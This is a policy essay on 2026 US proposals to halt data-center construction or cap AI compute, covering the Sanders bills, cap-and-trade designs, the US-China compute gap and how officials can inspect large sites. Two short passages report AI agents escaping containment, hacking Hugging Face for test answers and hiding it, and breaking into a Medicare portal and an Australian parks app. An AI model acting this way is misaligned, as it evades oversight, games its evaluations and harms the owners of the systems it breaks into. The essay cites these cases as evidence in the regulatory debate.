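A lease condition can influence how a company builds a data center, but some people want construction to slow or stop first. Environmental, consumer and community groups object to data centers' effects on the surrounding area, while AI safety advocates object to the AI models that may be trained there. The two groups would probably disagree about whether to allow a solar-powered data center that trains frontier models, but in 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote a bill that met both groups' demands.

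### Power bills, water and local consent

The environmental group Food & Water Watch backed that bill on the day of its launch. The group's *Sanders/AOC AI Data Center Act is Desperately Needed as Energy Bills Skyrocket* (2026) opens with the quotation "We mustn't allow another unchecked Silicon Valley scheme to profit off our backs."

The strongest complaint about bills is that data centers can raise the price of electricity itself, even if they pay for all their own grid upgrades. A typical American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year. If data centers raised the price by half a cent per kilowatt-hour, that household would pay about $53 more a year, roughly twice the $27 that the 2026 permitting act might save it on transmission. Slowing data center construction until new power plants catch up would address the cause of the increase. But in regions with spare power plants,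 a large new customer can lower other people's rates by sharing the fixed costs, so a national ban would also stop some projects that help ratepayers.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) cites International Energy Agency projections that US data-center emissions will grow 70 percent in a decade, to between 3.3 and 4.5 percent of the country's carbon dioxide from burning fuel. The agency also expects data centers worldwide to use about 1.2 trillion liters of water a year by 2030, more than double the current amount. That is only about 0.03 percent of global freshwater withdrawals, but water use is a much greater concern for a town that relies on one shrinking aquifer.

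The town may also have little say. Federal land lets a developer avoid local zoning, and the permitting act weakened the lawsuits neighbors could bring, a change 185 groups had opposed in October (Trotter, 2026, *185 Groups Slam Permitting Reform's Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers*). Residents who can't block a data center before it is built have little to bargain with afterward.

### The fear of losing control

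AI safety advocates, like investors, rely on scaling research showing that more compute produces more capable models. Developers can't yet reliably control the models they have, and they can buy chips much faster than they can solve that problem. Advocates therefore argue that every new data center does more to bring dangerous systems closer than to make them safe. Society can recover from a few years' delay in useful technology, but it may not recover from losing control of superintelligence, the term researchers use for a system that outperforms people at nearly everything.

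Some people who build AI share this fear. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

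Sanders also pointed to an OpenAI safety exercise in which more than a thousand AI agents escaped containment, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). This is good evidence that developers have trouble controlling current models. It is weaker evidence for limiting compute, because developers can also use more compute for safety research and testing. The case for a limit depends on capabilities improving faster than safety when both have plenty of compute.

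### The data-center moratorium bill

Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored the House version, whose text, dated June 4, has the same operative wording (U.S. House of Representatives, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

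The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* has a broader definition than its common description as a ban on data centers above 20 megawatts. A site of any size counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill leaves undefined. A site also counts if it exceeds 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts. The ban could therefore cover a 5-megawatt AI site, or a 30-megawatt site that stores bank records on dense racks.

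Twenty megawatts is a low threshold. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, it supports about 14,000 H100s, a seventh of the size at which owners had to report a cluster under Biden's 2023 executive order. At 40 percent utilization, those chips would take about 200 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

Under the bill, construction and upgrading could not "commence or proceed", so crews would have to stop work at half-finished sites, including OpenAI and Oracle's campus in Michigan. Data centers already running could keep operating.

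The pause has no end date, unlike New York's, which lasts up to a year. It would end only after Congress passed one or more laws that did all of the following:

- required federal approval of AI products before release, to check that they are safe and effective and don't threaten "the future of humanity"
- ensured that workers share in the gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses
- ensured that new data centers don't raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment
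- gave affected communities the power to accept or reject a data center, banned subsidies and required union jobs with strong labor standards
- expressly ended the moratorium.

The demand for product approval is a demand to license the release of models, but not their training. Sanders was using construction as leverage for a rule about models, since companies would get no new data centers if Congress refused to pass it. But Congress can't bind a future Congress, so lawmakers who grew tired of the pause could repeal it without meeting any of the conditions. The list of conditions is better understood as what its sponsors would bargain for.

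The bill would also require the Energy Department to publish a quarterly report on each data center's finances, water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs. The department could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. Officials could roughly estimate a site's computing power from its electricity use, but the reports would not cover what the owner is training. Owners would also have to certify that their sites have used no federal, state or local subsidies. The owner of Stargate's Abilene site could hardly do so, having received an 85 percent property tax break.

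When Sanders announced the bill, he combined the two groups' concerns in a single sentence, listing the economy, privacy, the environment and "even our very survival" (PC Gamer, *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction*). This alliance is broad but could split. A company that brought its own clean power and won a local vote might satisfy many residents without addressing safety advocates' concerns.

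### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed regulating AI models directly. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before deploying one, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

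*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. By the time they unveiled the bill on September 23, the sponsors had dropped "match" and were describing systems that exceed human ability.

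A second prohibition, which may matter sooner, would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say in their own press release that current models are automating research to build smarter AI. If the sponsors are right, the bill would outlaw models that companies already use. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

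People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls "the corporate death penalty". According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

The prohibitions in the sponsors' summary depend on what a system can do, and compute is secondary. The summary's closest reference to hardware is a call for export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence. A rule based on abilities can cover a dangerous model trained with little compute, but officials have to find and test the model, which is much harder than counting chips.

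Some people who take the risks seriously declined to support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its sponsors but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach". Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and AI critic, accepted in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposed a permanent ban by one country. He was responding to the bill's announcement, before the sponsors released the text.

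Neither bill has become law, and both expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He hopes some Republicans will support it.

### How a compute cap differs from a building ban

A building ban limits what companies can add, while a cap limits how much compute they can use. The Amazon campus at New Carlisle shows how much difference this makes. With the equivalent of 690,000 H100s at 40 percent use, it could complete

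690,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 8.7 × 10²⁷ operations in a year.

That is 87 times the threshold at which developers once had to report a training run, and Anthropic could do it without laying another brick. Here is how a construction ban compares with an imaginary cap of 10²⁷ operations on each training run:

| Project | Construction ban | Cap on each training run |
|---|---|---|
| A seven-month run of 5 × 10²⁷ operations at New Carlisle | Allowed | Forbidden |
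| A new 500-megawatt site that only answers users' questions | Forbidden | Allowed |
| New chips in an existing building | Forbidden if this counts as "upgrading" | Allowed |

The cap would allow a 500-megawatt data center next door, so residents have little reason to want it. Safety advocates have good reason to prefer it to a construction ban, although a ban would still slow the growth of future training runs.

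The moratorium bill's effect depends heavily on what "upgrading" means, and the bill doesn't define that word either. If the word covers replacing old chips with faster ones, the bill would cap the country's total AI compute near its current level. If it covers only the building and its power supply, companies could keep increasing their compute by about 40 percent a year on the same electricity.

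### Cap-and-trade for AI

Governments already cap some kinds of pollution by issuing a limited number of allowances that companies can trade. Bornstein and Bedi adapt this idea to AI. They want to promote efficiency, cut emissions, and help academics and small companies compete. They mention the danger of a few companies controlling very powerful AI, but they didn't design the system to prevent a catastrophe.

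One proposed cap would cover the computing power that large AI companies use each year to run models for customers. It would exclude training because its proponents think a blanket limit on AI development would be harsh and unrealistic. They estimate that OpenAI alone performs about 10²⁷ operations a year answering prompts.

The government would give each company free allowances, measured in units of power, according to the formula

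allowances = the company's computing output × efficiency benchmark × assistance factor.

Output is the number of operations the company performs. The benchmark is the power a reasonably efficient company would need for each operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but officials can raise it to reward clean energy or lower it to punish violations.

Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computing and the benchmark is one megawatt per unit. Each receives 100 allowances. The first needs 0.8 megawatts per unit, so it uses 80 allowances and can sell 20. The second needs 1.25, so it must buy 25 allowances or cut its computing to 80 units. This rewards efficiency but doesn't fix the total number of allowances, because if both companies double their computing, the formula eventually gives them twice as many. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to tighten each year, but growth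 in demand could easily outpace it. Companies would also have a reason to compute more this year to earn more allowances later.

Their evidence that the system reduces computing is a mathematical model, with no data from real companies. Each imaginary company weighs better performance against cost. Without trading, it performs

x = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1))

operations, where *a* is the cost of each operation and *k* describes how performance improves with more computing. With trading, it performs

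x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1)),

where *b* is the price of an allowance for one operation. If *k* is 1 and both *a* and *b* are 0.01, computing falls from 10 units to about 7.1, or 29 percent.

The number of allowances doesn't appear in the second formula. The fall in computing comes entirely from the price, which Bornstein and Bedi choose themselves. If every company were identical and received 10 units' worth of allowances, each would want to sell 2.9 and nobody would buy. The price would fall to zero and they would all go back to computing 10 units. The model shows, as expected, that companies compute less when computing costs more, but not that these allowances would be scarce enough to have a price.

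Someone worried about catastrophic risk would have to change the design considerably. The cap would need to cover training and have a fixed total. It would also need a separate limit on each training run, because otherwise one rich company could buy everyone else's allowances and train a single enormous model.

### Objections and replies

Companies may build in another country instead. Bornstein and Bedi call this "AI leakage", and they make their allowances free partly to discourage it. The moratorium bill goes further and would ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers in any country without comparable laws. The required laws are so demanding that probably no country would qualify, so even close allies would lose access. The ban would also depend heavily on US authority over chips made abroad with American technology, and it wouldn't stop China from using its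 own chips. The bill's findings quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in support of slowing down, but both said they would want other countries to slow down too. Leakage is therefore a strong objection to a long pause by the US alone and a weaker one to a short pause, since moving a gigawatt campus abroad also takes years. The superintelligence bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but its domestic pause would take effect without them.

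A cap may also become obsolete. In comments on a California policy report, the Institute for Law & AI warned that better chips and algorithms can make thresholds based on training compute outdated, though it wanted lawmakers to update such thresholds rather than abandon them. Bornstein and Bedi argue that export controls pushed DeepSeek to find more efficient methods, so a cap might speed up this kind of progress. But a cap would still stop growth from larger training runs. Suppose that each year the largest training runs triple in size and better algorithms make each operation three times as useful. Without a cap, effective compute grows 81-fold in two years. With a fixed cap it grows ninefold, and officials could reduce that further by lowering the cap if they had the authority to do so quickly.

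For safety advocates, the most damaging objection to a construction ban is that existing sites would keep running. The New Carlisle site is already large enough for training runs far beyond the old reporting threshold. Sanders can answer that the ban is meant to force Congress to regulate the models, and that it prevents the next, larger site in the meantime. That strategy works only if Congress acts before companies have made full use of what they already own. The objection matters less to residents, because a ban would still keep new data centers from raising their bills.

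Finally, a ban on new data centers would protect the companies that already have them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could charge more for computing power once nobody could build a competing site, and startups would have to rent from them. Free allowances based on output would also favor the largest users, who would receive the most, although an efficient startup could earn money by selling its surplus. The government could reduce this advantage by auctioning allowances or reserving some for new companies. A cap on individual training runs would help smaller rivals most, since only the richest developers can afford a run large enough to reach it.

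## Does more computing at home bring security and control?

How much a cap or a construction ban would hurt the country depends on what more compute does for it. Supporters of the buildout claim two benefits. The security claim is that more US compute makes the country safer against rivals, above all China. The governance claim is that the US government can control compute at home more easily than compute abroad. Either claim could be true without the other, since a data center in Texas might be easy to inspect and still do nothing to keep the US ahead.

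### Seven times the compute, seven months ahead

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one, which the analyst Dan Wang also gives in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts it at nine to one.

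Counting by owner makes the gap look wider. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five US companies owned 71 percent. Under either method, chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia don't count toward China's share. Smuggling also makes the totals uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, but the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

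The lead in models is much smaller. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, every frontier model from 2023 through 2025 came from the US, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. On the benchmarks DeepSeek published, the model matched US models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included two with unpublished questions.

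CAISI borrowed its method from school exams. It treats each model as a student with one level of ability and each task as a question with one level of difficulty, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are more than 12 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

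By other measures, China is much closer. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

A week later, the British and American government testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had asked K3 to attack 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated break-in at a company, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best US models completed 28.5. The lead therefore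 depends heavily on the task, and for national security, hacking is a better guide than web design. In November, Wang still put the overall lead at six to nine months.

### Whether building widens the lead

If the national-asset argument is right, the US lead in models should grow with its lead in compute. People who want conditions on data centers, such as IFP, would expect the lead to depend more on security, because a rival that steals or copies a model catches up at once. Advocates of a cap on compute would expect the US to keep most of its lead through a modest slowdown.

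The figures don't support the simple form of the national-asset prediction. Between early 2024 and the end of 2025, the five US companies' share of world compute rose from 63 to 71 percent and China's share fell, yet Chinese developers did not drop further behind. The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. The Decoder reports that the British institute found open-weight models trailed the frontier by six to ten months at the start of 2025 and by four to seven months in a later analysis.

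Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that China might have caught up entirely if the US had built less. They can also reply that the gap in ability may grow even if the lag in months doesn't. If US models start improving twice as fast, a rival eight months behind is as far behind in ability as one 16 months behind used to be.

The prediction about security is better supported, because some of China's progress comes from American models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers produce with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the US through distillation, smuggling and espionage. To the extent that Chinese developers rely on the US, a better American model also gives them more to copy.

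Federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports analysts' view that this is not the only explanation for China's progress in AI. Chinese developers have also become more efficient. Z.AI says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), match models three or four times larger.

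*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) provides the best evidence on what slows these companies. Z.AI missed its November date for a larger model, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation. On November 19, a new US rule began requiring licenses before Chinese companies can make large-scale use of advanced American chips in other countries. Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas compute would increase the time between major releases from six months to a year or more. These accounts come from unnamed people, and a company that wants the rule relaxed might exaggerate the damage. Still, they suggest that compute matters a great deal, and that Washington can affect the balance faster by restricting China's supply than by adding to US supply.

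A single decision to export chips could offset the computing lead the US gained from years of construction. The Council on Foreign Relations found that if the US sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in a year, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, so the sale would more than double its computing power. To restore a seven-to-one lead over China, the US would have to add the equivalent of 21 million H100s, or about 30 sites the size of New Carlisle in March 2026.

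China is also short mainly of chips. It may be adding power plants far faster than the US, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-speed memory as China's domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent.

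### What extra compute does buy

The security claim is stronger when it concerns how much AI a country can run. Parrack points out that even if Chinese models were just as good, the US could run about nine times as many copies of its own, in offices, laboratories or the armed forces. It could put several AI defenders against every AI attacker and have plenty left for other work. Building more data centers directly increases this advantage, which a rival can't copy the way it can copy a model.

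Compute speeds up research too, but with diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that a leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research 1.9 times as fast. That is close to a square-root rule:

research speed ∝ √compute.

Under that rule, a laboratory that doubles its compute works about 40 percent faster. Not all of the buildout goes to frontier research. In May 2026 Epoch AI noted that much of the world's AI compute was used outside the top laboratories, although the top laboratories' share was growing.

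Computing power helps a country attract AI researchers. Wang writes that researchers, including many from China, move to American laboratories for higher pay and access to more chips. A long moratorium on building data centers might slowly drive some of them away, a harm that a comparison of chip totals would leave out.

Data centers at home do little about the weakest points in the supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each stage is by squaring every supplier's percentage share and adding the squares, so a stage with a single supplier scores 10,000. Cloud computing scores 1,410. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100 because one firm does close to 90 percent of it, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000. These suppliers are mostly outside the US. If a war cut them off, existing American data centers would keep running,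 but nobody could add many more. China would suffer too. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip-supply disruptions as the US.

More US compute probably makes the country somewhat safer, mostly by letting it use more AI. It is much less clear that adding another gigawatt would improve security as much as protecting the models better or enforcing the chip rules more strictly.

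### What officials can see at a large site

A large data center is hard to hide anywhere. Epoch AI estimated the size of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia without visiting it, using satellite images, a model of how much power its cooling equipment can support, company statements and information about Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, with 170 megawatts of computing equipment. That is about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center by that measure.

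An estimate based on power alone would have been about 65 percent too high. At about 1.27 kilowatts of computing equipment per H100, 170 megawatts would support 133,000 H100s, but Huawei's chips do less work per watt. Officials need to know which chips are in the building to make a good estimate.

That is easier to learn about a site in the United States, which has local building permits, air permits for its generators, a deed and a request to the utility listing its planned load. The deed may name only a subsidiary set up for the project, but a court can order the company to say who owns it. Inspectors can ask for a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace safety, the Supreme Court held that inspectors generally need a warrant but don't have to suspect a particular violation to get one.

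None of these records shows what the computers are doing. A 500-megawatt site filled with H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about eight days, or it could spend those days answering questions from the public. Electricity use provides a hint, since public demand tends to rise and fall over the day while training can continue all night, but an owner can easily mix the two kinds of work. Officials need the owner's records or someone inside the building to find out which work is being done.

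### A US-owned site in the Gulf

American law doesn't stop at the border. The US can attach conditions to the export of chips, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018 a court can order a US cloud company to hand over data it controls abroad. The differences are in what officials can do without another government's help:

| Aim | In the US | In the Gulf, with a US owner |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the site's size | Satellite images, permits and utility records | Satellite images, and local records if the host shares them |
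| Get company documents | Court order to the owner | Court order to the US parent, which may conflict with local law |
| Look inside | Inspection, by warrant if necessary | Normally needs the host's consent |
| Stop the computers | Court order that US marshals can enforce | Order to the parent, or pressure through chip exports |

Locating data centers in the US therefore helps most with surprise inspections and forced shutdowns. It helps least with a reporting duty, because Congress could require a US company to report its clusters everywhere. The advantage is larger when a data center abroad would also have a foreign owner. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and has a complicated ownership structure whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. Trade records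 are also incomplete. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports.

A Gulf site also faces physical risks that a Texas site does not. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the buildout but could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Some of that investment pays for American sites, so building at home doesn't entirely remove exposure to a Gulf crisis.

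But courts can only enforce duties that exist, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Public sources also rarely give a full inventory of private clusters or show how heavily companies use them. Federal rules are strictest overseas, where the government has the least power to enforce them. Since November 2026 a Chinese company has needed a US license to get large amounts of computing power from American chips overseas, while an American company can train a model of any size in Texas without telling the federal government.

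OpenAI's accidents in 2026 are another example. Its agents broke into a non-public Medicare statistics portal and a state parks app in Australia, among other systems, and Parrack reports that the company has notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned behavior by its agents. American courts had jurisdiction over OpenAI throughout, but no federal rule required the company to prove its agents were under control before it ran them.

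### Whether growth raises the stakes

Those accidents also support safety advocates' fear that more compute will bring uncontrollable systems sooner, which would make the country less safe wherever the chips are. The danger increases if AI helps build better AI, because each generation leaves less time for safety work.

There is now good evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. The finding also covers only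 one company and tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest kind for AI to improve at.

It is harder to say how much of this depends on compute. AI systems that do research run on chips, and so do their experiments. But Anthropic was also adding compute quickly over these years, so we can't tell from the doubling how fast its research would have gone on a fixed number of chips. Parrack's estimate gives a rough idea. Under the square-root rule, a laboratory that lost half its compute would still do research at about 71 percent of its old speed. If that is right, a cap on research compute would slow this process considerably but not stop it, and a laboratory could make up some of the loss with better algorithms.

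Parrack proposes "pacing", which means deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute laboratories spend on it, while they continue to serve customers. If China put half its compute into research, a US laboratory could match that effort and leave the country with about 17 times China's compute for everything else:

(9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 17.

This calculation makes the subtraction for only one American laboratory. If four laboratories each matched China's whole research effort separately, the ratio would be 14, which is still very large. Parrack adds that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might not slow progress much overall. That is possible, but it assumes the slower pace would have prevented these failures.

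The plan depends on China's access to American chips and models staying limited. Parrack calls the US lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it by distilling or stealing models. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* also argues that the US has room to slow down, but says Washington should secure matching restraint from Beijing.

Pacing would let someone support both the buildout and a cap, since the cap would limit research, not the number of data centers. It would also depend completely on the governance claim. A company can do research and serve customers on identical chips in the same building, so officials would have to know how it divides its compute, which satellite images cannot show.

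### What would settle the two claims

The November chip rule is a fairly good test of the security claim because it cuts Chinese developers' compute while American construction continues. If CAISI repeats its measurements at the end of 2027 and finds that Chinese models have fallen from eight months behind to 14, compute matters a great deal and export controls exploit that effectively. If they are still eight months behind despite losing most of their overseas compute, algorithms and talent probably matter more. Investigators would also need figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on whether distillation had continued, since successful copying could hide the effect of losing chips.

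It is harder to test what American construction adds, because nobody can observe the same years without it. The best substitute would be figures from several developers on how much compute they used for research each quarter and how fast their models improved. If developers that doubled their research compute sped up that improvement by much more than 40 percent, the cases for building and for a cap would both be stronger than Parrack's estimate suggests.

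Congress could test whether data centers are easier to govern at home by requiring US companies to report every cluster above 10²⁰ operations a second, in the US and abroad, and sending inspectors to a random sample. If the foreign reports were as accurate as the domestic ones and inspectors got in as quickly, location would matter little for oversight. Supporters of building at home would have strong evidence if inspectors abroad waited months for the host government's permission or found chips missing.

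## What became of reporting, licensing and caps after January 2025

When Trump took office in January 2025, the Commerce Department had already begun collecting reports on large clusters and training runs. He ended the reporting requirement on his first day. Since then, developers have let officials examine frontier models mostly by agreement, and American companies have faced no legal limit on how much compute they use domestically. The 2026 permitting act, signed on December 3, introduced reporting on data centers' electricity.

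### The reporting duty Biden created

Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from companies to judge whether US industry can support the national defense. The order, published in the Federal Register, required companies to report both planned and finished models and to explain who owned and held the weights. Until the government wrote guidance on red-team testing, companies had to hand over any results they had on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and use of software flaws, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and models that copy or spread themselves.

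A separate clause directed the department to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model, and to get the same information from their foreign resellers. The rule would have covered, for example, a Chinese developer renting chips in Virginia to train one.

The department sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as building or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent system. The proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), would have worked like this:

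1. Every quarter, a company would notify the department if it was carrying out, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or the acquisition of a cluster above 10²⁰ operations a second.
2. The department would send questions about the company's training, security and red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. The company would have 14 days to complete an unfinished answer and seven days to answer follow-up questions.
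4. A company with nothing new to report would confirm this each quarter, and could stop after seven quarters in a row.

A notice due on April 15 would cover plans up to October 15, so officials would usually have learned of a large training run well before it started.

The proposal also raised the minimum network speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. It required companies to ignore "sparsity", a hardware shortcut that skips zeros and can double a chip's advertised speed, but still didn't specify which number format to use. It covered the foreign branches of US companies, so an American developer would have had to report a cluster in the Gulf as well as one in Texas.

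The reporting burden was small. The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the new reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of one employee's time. Agencies have an incentive to underestimate the paperwork they create, but even ten times as much would hardly matter to a company spending billions of dollars on chips. The law also made the answers confidential, which helped companies worried about rivals but meant the public would learn little.

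The department defended this system with a version of the national-asset argument. It said the defense industry would need frontier models to stay internationally competitive, so the government had to know how many companies were building them and whether it should "stimulate development". The department also wanted to know which models were reliable and secure enough for the military to use. Its argument treated safety mainly as a question of whether models would be reliable enough to use in weapons.

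### How the duty ended

According to Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, an annotated page of the US Code, Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, and three days later ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under it. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any of those actions that hindered America's "global AI dominance", and grant any exemptions they could in the meantime.

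The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) was still a proposed rule, and so not binding, when Biden left office in January 2025. Public comments had closed three months earlier, in October 2024. The policy database AGORA still lists the rule as a proposal.

The government's power to require the reports came from the Defense Production Act rather than Biden's order, so a later president could require them again without a new AI statute, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act. Companies might then sue, arguing that Congress meant the Act to cover goods like tanks and steel, not safety tests. A reporting requirement that Congress wrote specifically for AI would be harder to challenge in court and harder for the next president to revoke.

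### State duties and the December 2025 order

States have filled part of the gap. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, kept the federal threshold of 10²⁶ operations for deciding which models it covers. But it doesn't require developers to list their clusters, so the state gets more information about a company's risk management than about its computing capacity.

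In December 2025 Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so it used indirect pressure. It created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some leftover broadband money from states with "onerous" laws, and told agencies to consider similar conditions on other grants.

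The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a review of state AI laws, with special attention to those that might force developers to "disclose or report information" in violation of the First Amendment. The constitutional theory is that making a company publish a safety report forces it to speak. Courts often let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts, so a duty to report a serious accident would probably be easier to defend than a duty to publish the company's opinion of its own risks.

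The order still left room for some reporting requirements. Once the review came out, the Federal Communications Commission was to consider a "reporting and disclosure standard" that would override conflicting state laws. A standard copied from SB 53 would extend California's duties to the whole country, but one that required only a one-page annual form could replace three state systems with almost nothing. The order's goal of a "minimally burdensome" national policy suggests the standard would be closer to the short form.

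The order also asked White House advisers to draft a law overriding state AI rules, with a little-noticed exception that matters more for compute. The draft was not to override otherwise lawful state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general permitting reforms. A state moratorium on data centers would therefore survive the proposed law. A state that required owners to report large clusters could argue that the exception covered its rule too. The task force could still sue the state, because the exception limits only what the advisers may propose to Congress.

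The pressure did not stop states from acting. New York's governor signed that state's law days after Trump's order.

### What electricity reports can and cannot show

The 2026 permitting act, which became law on December 3, also deals with reporting. Senator Heinrich, one of its sponsors, said in a November fact sheet cited by Edwards that the bill would require utilities to report their electricity sales to data centers separately. Utilities have mostly counted these sales with those to offices, shops and other commercial customers, so officials had to estimate the total. The Energy Department estimated that data centers used about 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 and forecast between 6.7 and 12 percent for 2028, a range wide enough to make planning very difficult.

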